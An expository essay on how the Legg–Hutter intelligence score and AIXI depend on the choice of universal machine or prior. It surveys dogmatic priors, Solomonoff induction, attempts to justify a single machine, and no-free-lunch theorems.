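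As long as AIXI follows the dogma, its observations provide no evidence against it. The punishing environment and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to everything AIXI observes, so the ratio of their weights is still 100 to 1 after a million rounds.

AIXI also needs to follow π only for a limited time to be practically the same agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, two agents that act alike for the first 459 rounds have values within 0.01 of each other in every environment. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and π has positive expected reward after each of them, so AIXI follows π throughout if ε is small enough. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy, computable or not, is the only optimal policy under some universal prior.

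### What this does to the score

Corollary 13, one of three that apply these constructions to the Legg–Hutter score, keeps the score fixed and gives AIXI a different prior. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that minimises its expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister". Its behaviour is uncomputable, but a program can come as close to the minimum as one likes by storing a table of the agent's actions for enough of the early rounds. A dogmatic prior based on that program makes AIXI imitate it. This version of AIXI updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, yet it scores almost as badly as any agent can. AIXI is therefore a family of agents, with at least one for each universal prior, and the same score can rank some of them at the top and others near the bottom.

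Corollary 14 keeps AIXI fixed and changes the weights used to score agents. The construction requires knowing only AIXI's first action. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which that action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. If the remaining weight is 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

According to Corollary 15, any computable agent can come within ε of the highest score on some universal machine. If the score uses a dogmatic prior based on the agent, AIXI with that prior has the highest score and behaves almost exactly like the agent, so the agent's score must be almost as high. An agent that does nothing is computable, so on some universal machine no agent beats it by more than ε. The prior in that case puts nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes any activity. The agent's high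 score there reflects how well its behaviour suits the prior and implies nothing about what it could do elsewhere.

Leike also describes a machine that disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, without changing any weight. AIXItl considers only programs that come with a proof that they don't overstate the reward they will earn. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Leike's machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one, but it also searches for a contradiction in the axioms and would report an impossibly high reward if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, this never happens. But by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out the false report for any program. AIXItl then has no verified programs to choose from. The way the machine is described therefore matters,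 even though both descriptions produce the same complexities.

### Why prediction recovers and action may not

Solomonoff induction uses the same kind of prior, but a bad choice of machine harms it much less. Suppose a predictor always picks the next bit whose programs have more total weight. Each time it is wrong, it eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong bit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated. If that program is ℓ bits long, its weight is 2^(−ℓ), so the total can halve at most ℓ times, and the predictor makes at most ℓ errors. On a machine where this program is 100 bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^30, but the maximum number of errors rises by only 100. Leike concludes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of the machine.

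This guarantee applies to exact calculations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only come close to the ideal mixture, as a trained neural network might. Averaged over environments according to the prior, a small approximation gap η adds only a small error, but in a particular environment with weight w it can add as much as η/w, up to a constant factor. Li and Teng prove this with a predictor that is perfect except after one rare opening sequence, when it guesses at random for a long time. The flaw hardly affects its average performance but causes large errors in an environment that always begins with that sequence. An extra 100 bits can therefore multiply an approximate predictor's worst-case additional error by about 10^30, while an exact predictor would make at most 100 more errors.

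Even if its calculations are exact, an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behaviour correctly, but a dogmatic version of AIXI can be right about everything that happens to it and still be wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A rule that gets only every third bit right earns an average reward of 1/3. AIXI with a dogmatic prior based on that rule will stick to it, although random guessing would earn an average of 1/2. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI playing a poor slot machine as long as the machine's average payout is above zero. AIXI avoids this problem in the prediction task if it maximizes only its next reward, because the prospect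 of zero reward forever then doesn't affect its choice.

More exploration seems the obvious remedy, since AIXI explores too little under any universal prior. Leike reports a theorem of Laurent Orseau's that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, because its current strategy looks good enough and another trial doesn't seem worthwhile. If a better option opens up later, AIXI never finds it. An agent that uses *Thompson sampling* explores more. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proved that the expected gap between such an agent's value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero, whatever positive weights it gave the environments at the start.

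An agent can act optimally "from its current position" even after a mistake it can't undo. Suppose the first action leads to heaven and the second to hell in one environment, and the reverse in another. Trying an action reveals which environment the agent is in, but if the action was the wrong one, the agent can no longer use the information. In hell, everything it does is optimal, because nothing makes any difference. Some environments really do punish a single deviation forever, so a rule that tells agents to try every action they fear would ruin them there. The agent has to make its first choice without evidence, so only the prior can guide it.

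Traps of this kind make the difference between prediction and action so large. Leike shows that in environments where agents can recover from mistakes, Thompson sampling's average loss per round, compared with the best policy, goes to zero under some conditions on discounting. Where mistakes can be permanent, exploration may disable the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes overcoming dogmatic beliefs through safe exploration as an open problem. It also shows that the problem can be worse for agents that predict their own actions, because such an agent may treat deviating, in itself, as evidence that it lives in a world with low rewards.

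An agent's Legg–Hutter score counts rewards from the first round, so early losses would lower it even if the agent later recovered completely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry 63 percent of the weight. A predictor that made its 100 additional errors in those rounds would lose most of its possible value in that environment, even if it never made another mistake.

### Do ordinary machines disagree?

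These theorems all show that the ranking is absurd on some universal machines, but not that two machines designed for ordinary purposes would rank the same agents differently. Hibbard's machine has a one-bit program for whichever environment its designer wants to favour. The machine behind the indifference prior works for one particular lifetime, and a dogmatic prior needs a program for the agent it favours. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their two priors should count as unnatural.

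Choosing a universal machine is like choosing a scoring table for the decathlon. Someone could write a table in which only the javelin counts. But to find out whether the two tables in use rank real athletes differently, someone had to score the same performances on both.

Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the Legg–Hutter score. Legg and Veness tested only variants of BF, which probably share many short programs, so the stable ranking they found is only weak evidence about machines with a different design.

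Even a simple machine has biases. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, based a test for language models on a machine called F, which has five instructions and a tape of bits. They ran all 86 million valid programs with up to 13 instructions. Because F's blank tape consists of zeros, outputs with many zeros are easy to produce, and the first bit of the output is a 1 with a probability of only 0.278. On a mirror image of F, with a blank tape of ones, the first bit would be a 0 with a probability of 0.278. The two machines are equally simple, but on F an agent that bets on 0 in the first round would beat one that bets on 1, and on the mirror image it would lose.

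Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by combining F with its mirror image, but a machine can have other biases that are harder to spot. Their test compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers with the exact probabilities that follow from F's programs. Some models answered up to 92 percent of the questions correctly. Even so, in 45 of the 46 cases where the test could measure a model's probabilities, those probabilities were further from F's than the probabilities of a predictor that treats every next symbol as a random keystroke. The gap might come from a weakness of the models or a peculiarity of F, and Ozelim and Zenil warn against interpreting it as irrationality. They describe their scores, and most of their rankings of models, as relative to F. They have not run a direct test on a second machine.

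A test could settle the matter by estimating the same agents' scores on several universal machines that different people designed for other purposes, such as BF, a small version of the programming language Lisp and a standard Turing machine. It would use the same number of rounds and the same treatment of rewards on each machine, and sample enough programs to distinguish a real change of order from sampling error. A random agent will probably come last on most ordinary machines, so the informative comparisons are between capable learners with different strengths, such as a fast learner with a simple model and a slow one with a rich model. If these learners kept their order on every machine tested, the ranking would be invariant for practical purposes, even if it changed on contrived machines. If their order changed, anyone who wanted to keep the ranking would need a reason to prefer one machine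 to the others.

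## Attempts to justify one machine or one prior

One way to avoid choosing a machine is to accept only what holds on all of them. *Realism about the external world* takes this approach to prediction. On every universal machine, the probability that a run of 1s continues with another 1 approaches certainty as the run gets longer, so the theory predicts this. The same rule would leave no rankings by Legg–Hutter score, because if two agents have different scores on one universal machine, another machine reverses their order. Anyone who wants a ranking has to argue for a particular machine, or at least for a restricted set of machines.

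### The smallest machine

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested using the universal machine with the fewest states. Preferring small machines would exclude one with a one-bit program for some complicated environment, because such a machine has to contain a description of that environment, which makes it large.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its state, which is a small internal memory, and the symbol it is reading together determine what it does next. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it has enough symbols, or only two symbols if it has enough states. The smallest universal machines that researchers had found by 2009 therefore have quite different numbers of states and symbols.

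| States | Symbols | States × symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 |

The machine at the top of the table has the fewest states, the one at the bottom has the fewest symbols, and the two tie when the number of states is multiplied by the number of symbols.

Many of the tiny machines in the table are universal only in a looser sense than the proof of the invariance theorem requires. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) explains that Solomonoff called a machine U universal if, for every machine V, there is a fixed string that makes U behave like V when placed in front of V's programs. The proof depends on such a string. These tiny machines can compute anything computable, but only after the program is rewritten in a special code, which may be many times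 longer than the original.

Choosing a small machine wouldn't remove simple biases either. Ozelim and Zenil's machine F and its mirror image are the same size, but one favors betting on 0 in the first round and the other favors betting on 1. A machine's instructions also don't specify which pattern on the tape counts as a high reward. Someone has to add that convention, and the count of states and symbols doesn't include it.

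### A random walk among machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to identify unnatural machines without counting their parts. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to simulate. For example, suppose an ordinary machine is modified so that it prints a fixed string of a million coin tosses if its input is the single bit 0, and runs as before on the rest of its input if the first bit is 1. The modified machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to simulate the modified one, because the program has to include the string.

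To turn this into numbers, he imagined a random walk among universal machines. If you fix the first bit of a universal machine's input, you get another machine, which reads the remaining bits. At least one of the two possible first bits gives a machine that is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or to one chosen by coin toss if both are universal, and then repeats the step. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares, called a *stationary distribution*, would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give probabilities that don't depend on any one machine.

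Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. He constructed an endless series of universal machines, in which the first reads one bit, the second two, the third three, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are 0, the walk goes back to an ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves to the next machine in the series. The chance of going back is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on, so the chance of never going back is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 percent. The walk can reach this series from any universal machine. It therefore visits each machine only a finite number of times, and its long-run share of time at each one is zero.

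Müller also gave a second, more general proof. Suppose a computable rule renames all the strings that machines can output. Every machine then has a counterpart that produces the renamed outputs, and the counterparts simulate one another exactly as the originals do. Natural weights would therefore have to be the same for a machine and its counterpart, so a string and its new name would have the same probability. But renaming can turn a given string into any of infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. Müller's example is a box of gas. One person might describe it by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another lists the velocities first, and nothing about the gas makes either description the right one. He thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail for this reason.

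The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set switches to a fixed machine V whenever a particular codeword appears in the input. With a three-bit codeword, V gets at least an eighth of the weight. But someone has to choose V and the codeword, and renaming the outputs gives another set that works equally well.

### A limit on the length of simulation programs

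A less ambitious proposal, which Leike and Hutter trace to Hutter's 2005 book, starts from one ordinary machine and admits another only if a short program can simulate it on the ordinary machine. One could also require that a short program simulate the ordinary machine on the other one. Leike and Hutter work out whether the machines behind their two bad priors would meet these requirements.

| Prior | Running its machine on the ordinary one | Running the ordinary one on its machine |
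|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m rounds | The bits needed to describe m, plus a constant | m bits |
| Dogmatic prior for a policy π | The bits needed to describe π and ε, plus a constant | log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up |

Here ε is the expected reward below which AIXI abandons the dogma. If ε is 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. (The exact weights in Leike and Hutter's proof would make it 8.) That is no longer than one typed character, and far shorter than an interpreter for one programming language written in another. A limit on extra bits strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would exclude nearly everything else. Such a limit is more effective against the indifference prior. With a lifetime of 1,000 rounds, the number of extra bits is 1,000, so a limit of 500 would exclude it.

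In the other direction, the length of the program depends on the policy. A dogma that consists of 1,000 arbitrary choices between two actions takes about 1,000 bits to describe, while "always choose action 0" takes only a few. The rest of the program must run an ordinary mixture of environments, compare each action with the policy, and give no reward after the first mismatch. Leike and Hutter leave the length of this part as an unspecified constant, but it seems to need only a few lines of code. A limit loose enough to admit two ordinary programming languages would probably admit this machine as well. Limits in this direction therefore exclude elaborate dogmas but allow the simplest ones, including the one under which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

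Leike and Hutter themselves object that such a limit "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine. Two people who start from different ordinary machines will admit different sets.

Even a strict limit would allow large differences. Li and Teng consider a predictor that learns from environments drawn with one machine's weights and then faces environments drawn with another's. If the complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the predictor's approximation gap can count up to 4^c times as much in the new setting, ignoring a constant factor. When c = 10, 4^c is about a million.

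### Symmetric machines

Another approach is to require that the machine satisfy a symmetry condition. Legg and Veness did this in their test by also running each program with its rewards negated. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) develops the theory. It allows rewards between −1 and 1 and gives every environment a *dual*, which is the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual.

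Given a suitable way of encoding histories, any universal machine can be made symmetric by adding an extra bit to the start of every program. The new machine runs the rest of the program as usual if this bit is 0, and reverses the sign of every reward if it is 1. Each program for an environment then has a partner of the same length for the dual environment.

On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, or 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it gains reward by luck in one environment, it loses the same amount in the dual, which has the same weight. This rules out one of the absurd results above, because an agent that does nothing ignores its rewards and so can't score close to the best agent unless no agent scores much above 0.

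Symmetry is possible here because reversing a sign produces only two versions of an environment, which can share their weight equally, whereas Müller's renamings produce infinitely many, which cannot. Alexander and Hutter note that the same method works for relabelling a finite set of actions, so one can also build a machine on which the actions' labels make no difference.

But symmetry doesn't determine which of two learners is better. Suppose there are two buttons, and in each round one of them gives a reward and the other an equal punishment. The stakes are 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. In one type of environment the rewarding button is always the same, and in the other it switches every round. The table shows the values of two agents, averaged over which button is the rewarding one in the first round.

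| Agent | Same button | Alternating buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a reward, switches after a punishment | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Switches after a reward, repeats after a punishment | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Reversing the rewards or relabelling the buttons never turns an environment of one type into the other. A machine can therefore have both symmetries and still give most of the weight to either column. Alexander and Hutter mention this possibility in a footnote about a symmetric machine on which one environment and its dual dominate the score.

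Legg and Hutter expected a random agent to score lowest among agents that aren't trying to do badly. The example also shows an exception to this, because the agent in the second row isn't trying to do badly but does worse than chance if the button stays the same.

Alexander and Hutter discuss whether a strongly negative score should count as high intelligence. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test must know the answers, and if an agent reliably earns punishments, you could make good use of it by reversing the signs of its rewards. They regard the score and its absolute value as equally valid measures. The score measures performance, and the absolute value measures the ability to drive rewards consistently up or down. With absolute values, the two agents in the table would tie on every symmetric machine.

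They also suggest that dependence on the machine may be useful. For instance, one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments have short programs. That would be a reasonable use of the formula, but it would not define a single general quantity.

### What a predictor already knows

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give up on an absolute standard of simplicity. They argue that a learner cannot get its first inductive bias from experience, and they propose a bias towards whatever is *accessible*, meaning whatever a short instruction can retrieve or compute from the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. Ebtekar and colleagues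 use the term *information vantage point* for everything that a predictor can already draw on.

Formally, they give a universal machine a second input tape, called an *oracle*. The first tape holds a program as usual, and the oracle holds background information q, such as a snapshot of the internet. A program can look things up on the oracle, so it can be short even if it uses a large database or complicated software. Solomonoff induction with this background information, written M^q, weights programs by their length on the machine with access to q. If q contains a Lisp interpreter, the machine can run any Lisp program with only a pointer to the interpreter added to the program's length. Starting with an awkward machine therefore makes little difference, provided that q contains a better one.

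The main result, Theorem 3, compares M^q with any rival predictor. It measures errors by *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability 1/2 to what then happened loses 1 bit, one that gave it 1/4 loses 2 bits, and so on. If p is the rival's code and x is the data, then

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I(p : x) + c

where c depends only on the machine. I(p : x) is the information that p contains about x beyond what is in q, and it is measured by how many bits less M^q would lose on x if it also had access to p. Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses. A rival with a copy of the results loses nothing, while M^q loses about 1,000 bits, which is how much the copy says about the data. A rival without any such information can't beat M^q by more than c.

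The proof uses the fact that a random program with access to p has a fixed chance of being the instruction to run p. The mixture with access to p therefore assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability the rival assigns, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The rival can thus beat M^q only by about as much as access to p would have helped.

A second theorem rules out any procedure for creating such information. If a 50-bit program generates rivals, their information about the data averages at most 50 bits plus a constant, even if the program uses random numbers and everything in q. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that M^q may predict badly, but no realistic alternative will do much better.

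I think this is the best available reason for preferring one prior, because it doesn't assume that the world is simple. But it supports only a particular predictor at a particular time. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a finite q can be built into another universal machine, and that M^q is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. They also say that people with different vantage points must still agree on the underlying machine for the constants to be small for everyone.

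A definition of an intelligence score would have to specify whose vantage point sets the weights. An evaluator with chess software on the oracle can specify the game in a few bits, which would raise Deep Blue's score. Without the software, the evaluator would need a longer program to specify the rules. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly observe that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is easy to retrieve now but would have looked inaccessible in 1960.

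The predictions also depend on how the predictor uses its background information. Suppose it has already seen a long run of 0s. If the run is part of the sequence it is predicting, the probability of a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the run is on the oracle and the predictor starts a new sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed level, however long the run is. An evaluator would have to decide whether an agent's past counts as part of the test or as preparation for it.

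### From prediction to action

Theorem 3 compares two predictors on the same data, so it doesn't cover what an agent would have seen if it had acted differently. Suppose the documents on an agent's oracle contain the false claim that a red button will destroy the agent. If the agent never presses the button, it never discovers the mistake, and its predictions still satisfy Theorem 3. A dogmatic prior is therefore still possible, with the dogma now stored on the oracle.

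The guarantee can fail even without traps if a predictor must choose one outcome instead of assigning probabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a predictor that must guess 0 or 1 and loses a point for each mistake. An adversary who always picks the bit that the predictor considers less likely can make every guess wrong. On the same sequence, at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time, although these rules contain almost no information about the sequence. With log loss, the predictor can hedge by giving both bits a probability near 1/2, but it can't hedge with a single guess. No program generates the adversary's sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that anything like it would arise naturally. They hope to find a bound for other kinds of loss.

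Background information can still help an agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI, because other systems start with a lot of knowledge about Earth. An oracle with accurate information about roads would make crashes less likely while the agent was learning. The benefit would depend on whether the information was true and covered the traps the agent met, and no theorem guarantees either.

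### Does Solomonoff induction support Occam's razor?

Defenders of the Legg–Hutter score, which gives most of its weight to simple environments, sometimes cite Solomonoff induction as evidence that a preference for simplicity leads to success. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that it provides no such evidence. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns any computable pattern because its mixture gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and it would do so whether short or long programs got the larger weights. The class of such predictors can also be defined without reference to program length, and every predictor prefers "simple" data under some measure of description length.

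He is equally sceptical of treating Solomonoff induction as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. An argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always outputs a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The program's output is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Practical approximations have to be computable, so they all lack the property that made Solomonoff induction attractive as an ideal, which is that it can learn every computable pattern.

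For any computable predictor, there is a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Advising researchers to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore amounts to little more than advising them to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg would rather they ask which inductive biases their algorithms have and what kinds of data those biases suit.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that M^q isn't computable and present it as the optimum for unlimited computing power. They avoid part of Sterkenburg's criticism because they don't claim that short programs are likely to be true. Their argument concerns the rivals a predictor could realistically face. Fixing the oracle also leaves less freedom to call an arbitrary system an approximation. But it doesn't show that one computable approximation is better than another, which a designer would want to know.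 It also doesn't support the Legg–Hutter weights, which apply to the environments an agent may meet, because Theorem 3 makes no assumption about where the data come from.

### Software without a body

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett objects to attributing intelligence to software. He argues that a program does nothing until hardware interprets it, and that the same program may behave differently on other hardware. He compares the separation of software from hardware to the separation of mind from body. On this view, claims about how well AIXI performs are subjective because they depend on an interpreter that the theory does not specify.

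The objection applies to AIXI's prior and to the weights in the score, but not to the agents being scored, because Legg and Hutter define an agent by the actions it takes after each history, and any interpretation happens before those actions.

Bennett instead describes the agent as part of its environment. Its body can distinguish only a finite number of facts, which make up its vocabulary. In his account, the agent should choose the *weakest* hypothesis that fits its observations, meaning the one that covers the most possible situations the vocabulary can describe. If a lamp has come on each time Ann flipped a switch on a Monday, "flipping the switch turns on the lamp" is weaker than "Ann turns on the lamp on Mondays". *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) reports experiments with binary arithmetic in which the weakest hypothesis generalised between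 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

He also proves that no other rule does at least as well on every task and better on some, provided that all tasks are equally likely. This replaces a prior over programs with a uniform prior over tasks, which also needs justifying. The vocabulary matters too, because a body with different senses would distinguish different facts, and a hypothesis that covers the most situations in one vocabulary may not do so in another. Bennett can reply that a body's vocabulary is a physical fact, unlike the choice of a reference machine. That would make the measure definite for each body, but comparing two agents with different bodies would still require a common set of tasks.

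## What no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Giving every environment the same weight seems to avoid preferring one machine or prior to another. This is possible for a finite set of environments, but not for the infinite set in the Legg–Hutter score. A *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that, with these equal weights, all methods perform equally well on average. Such theorems exist for search, learning and agents, each with its own conditions.

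### Search

The best-known version comes from Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). It considers a finite set of points to try, such as mixtures of chemicals for a drug, where each point has one of a finite set of values, such as a recovery rate. A search method picks the next point based on the points tried so far and their values. A problem is any assignment of values to points, so with ten points and two possible values there are 2^10 = 1,024 problems.

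Under the theorem, any two methods have the same probability of finding a given series of values after the same number of tries, averaged over all problems with equal weight. They therefore tie on every measure of success that depends only on those values, such as the best value found so far. On average, a method that moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner than one that moves towards lower values, and neither beats picking points at random.

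Besides finite sets and equal weights, the theorem requires that a method never try the same point twice, or that repeats not count. Success must also depend only on the values found, not on computing time. The theorem also covers randomized methods.

When all problems have equal weight, the values seen so far carry no information about the rest. If nine of the ten points have been seen and all have the value 1, two problems still fit those values, one where the tenth point is 1 and one where it is 0.

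### Learning

A learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to predict the labels of others. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the no-free-lunch theorem for a finite set of inputs, each with one fixed label from a set of k labels. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learner's error rate on the unseen inputs is (k − 1)/k, the same as for random guessing.

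For example, if a lamp is on (1) or off (0) on each of three days, there are eight possible histories. A learner sees days 1 and 2 and predicts day 3.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Predicts the same as day 2 | Predicts the opposite of day 2 | Always predicts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
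| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each learner is right in four of the eight histories. The histories come in pairs that differ only on day 3. A learner sees the same first two days in both members of a pair, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right in exactly one. This holds for any rule that predicts day 3 from the first two days.

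The same count works for any finite case. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs whose labels have been seen, k^(n−m) labellings fit the data. Each possible label for a given unseen input appears in k^(n−m−1) of them, which is one in k.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. The inputs 4, 8 and 11 have the labels 4, 8 and 11 respectively, and the task is to predict the label of 0. These three observations fit 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion), and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for 19^15 of them. Most people would say 0, because the rule seems to be f(x) = x, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits and gives 9, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12.

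The second formula needn't come from a more flexible set of candidates than f(x) = x does. The rule f(x) = x belongs to the set of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members, and the second formula belongs to the set of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361. Choosing from a small set instead of a huge one makes it less likely that a rule fits three observations by luck, but learning theory doesn't determine which small set contains the true function. The second set looks contrived, but if the second formula is the true function, that set contains it and the set of straight lines doesn't. Preferring low powers of x isn't safe either, because it does badly on the function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest, which is just as easy to describe.

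### Agents

Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents (his Proposition 2). His environments have a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, observation and reward. Environments with the same number of states have equal weight, but larger ones can count for more or less than smaller ones. An environment must also never return to an earlier state before the test ends. Under these conditions, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, for example, every agent scores 0.5, including one that acts at random.

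The proof pairs environments that differ in a single reward. For example, each environment that gives a reward of 0 for pressing the left button in state 7 is paired with the one that gives 1 for that action and is otherwise identical. An agent can't tell the two apart before it reaches state 7, so in any given round it is equally likely in both to reach that state and press left. State 7 never recurs, so the agent collects that reward at most once. Across each pair, rewards of 0 and 1 are therefore equally likely. The same is true of every state and action, so the average reward across environments is 0.5 in every round, whatever the agent does.

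The ban on returning to a state plays the same role as the ban on repeated tries in search, and the result fails without it. Suppose an environment has a single state and two buttons, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. There are four such environments, weighted equally. Three agents press left in the first round and differ in the second.

| Second round | Average in round 1 | Average in round 2 | Average of both |
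|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats if paid, otherwise switches | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Presses left again | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Switches if paid, otherwise repeats | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If the second round took place in a new state with its own rewards, all three would score 0.5. Equal weights on one-state environments already favour learning, because a button that is rewarded once will be rewarded again. So whether equal weighting is neutral depends on what counts as one environment. Hibbard similarly notes that several machines in his model can behave identically, so counting machines equally gives more weight to behaviours that many machines share.

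Hibbard thinks the ban on repeated states is realistic. By the second law of thermodynamics, some irreversible process is always happening somewhere, so the universe as a whole never returns exactly to an earlier state. He considers the equal weighting of environments unrealistic, because under it an agent can learn nothing about an environment's future from its past. People predict by noticing that a situation resembles earlier ones. He therefore suggests environments written in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, where similar actions usually have similar results.

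Hibbard also wanted a universal machine that makes all agents nearly equal on the Legg–Hutter score itself. His construction didn't provide one, because the score counts each behaviour once, however many machines produce it. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior later achieved this near-equality for agents with a finite lifetime.

### When the theorems hold

The search theorem does not require all problems to be equally likely. According to Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie on every measure of success if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that rearranging the values that any problem in the set assigns to its points always gives another problem in the set. For example, the three ways to hide a prize under one of three cups form such a set,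 so if they are equally likely, no order of looking is better than another. If the prize is under the first cup more often than under the others, some orders are better than others.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result...*, shows that the theorem holds exactly when, whatever the searcher has seen, every untried point has the same chance of having any given value. Suppose 1,000 designs are tested from each of two families, and the first family averages 0.7 while the second averages 0.3. Someone who accepts the theorem's condition has to regard this difference as a coincidence, and should not expect the next design from the first family to score higher than the next from the second.

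Igel and Toussaint point out that very few sets of problems are closed under permutation. With ten points and two values, I count 2,047 non-empty closed sets out of about 2^1024 sets, or roughly one in 10^305. But this is reassuring only if real sets of problems are like sets picked at random, which again assumes equal weights, this time for sets of problems rather than individual problems. Wolpert and Macready showed that if you average over all the ways of distributing probability among problems, every method is again as good as every other.

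Streeter has a better argument, based on program size. In one of his examples, a 500-byte string describes each candidate design and each score takes 4 bytes. A table of every score would fill 2^4005 bits, whereas the software that calculates real scores takes up perhaps tens of megabytes. Suppose we consider only functions that programs under some length limit can compute. These will include a simple function with many different values, but there are too few short programs to produce all of its rearrangements, so the theorem fails. For 32-byte designs and 1-byte scores, it fails for any limit between some tens of bytes and about 10^78 bits. Streeter acknowledges that this proves only that some methods differ on some measure of success, and he had not shown that any of them beats random search.

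### How large the advantage is

Solomonoff's universal prior also makes some methods better than others on average, because it gives simple functions more weight than most of their rearrangements. How much a good method gains differs between search and learning.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that some search methods find the maximum sooner than others once the set of points is large enough. They also proved that every method's expected number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points, so no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor.

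Needle-in-a-haystack problems, in which one point has the value 1 and all the others 0, limit how well any search method can do on average under the universal prior. With a million points, specifying the needle's position takes only about 20 bits, while describing a typical function takes about a million, so the prior gives needle problems substantial weight. But a searcher who finds a 0 learns only that the needle is somewhere else, and needs about 500,000 tries on average. If needle problems had 1 percent of the weight, spread evenly over positions, every method would average at least about 5,000 tries, or 5 million with a billion points.

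The constant factor may be enormous, though. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, one of the proofs guarantees only that the expected number of tries is at least about 2^(−100) times the number of points, which is no obstacle in practice. Everitt and colleagues warn against being too gloomy about their result, but they conclude that simplicity isn't enough to make a function easy to search, and they don't know what criterion should replace it.

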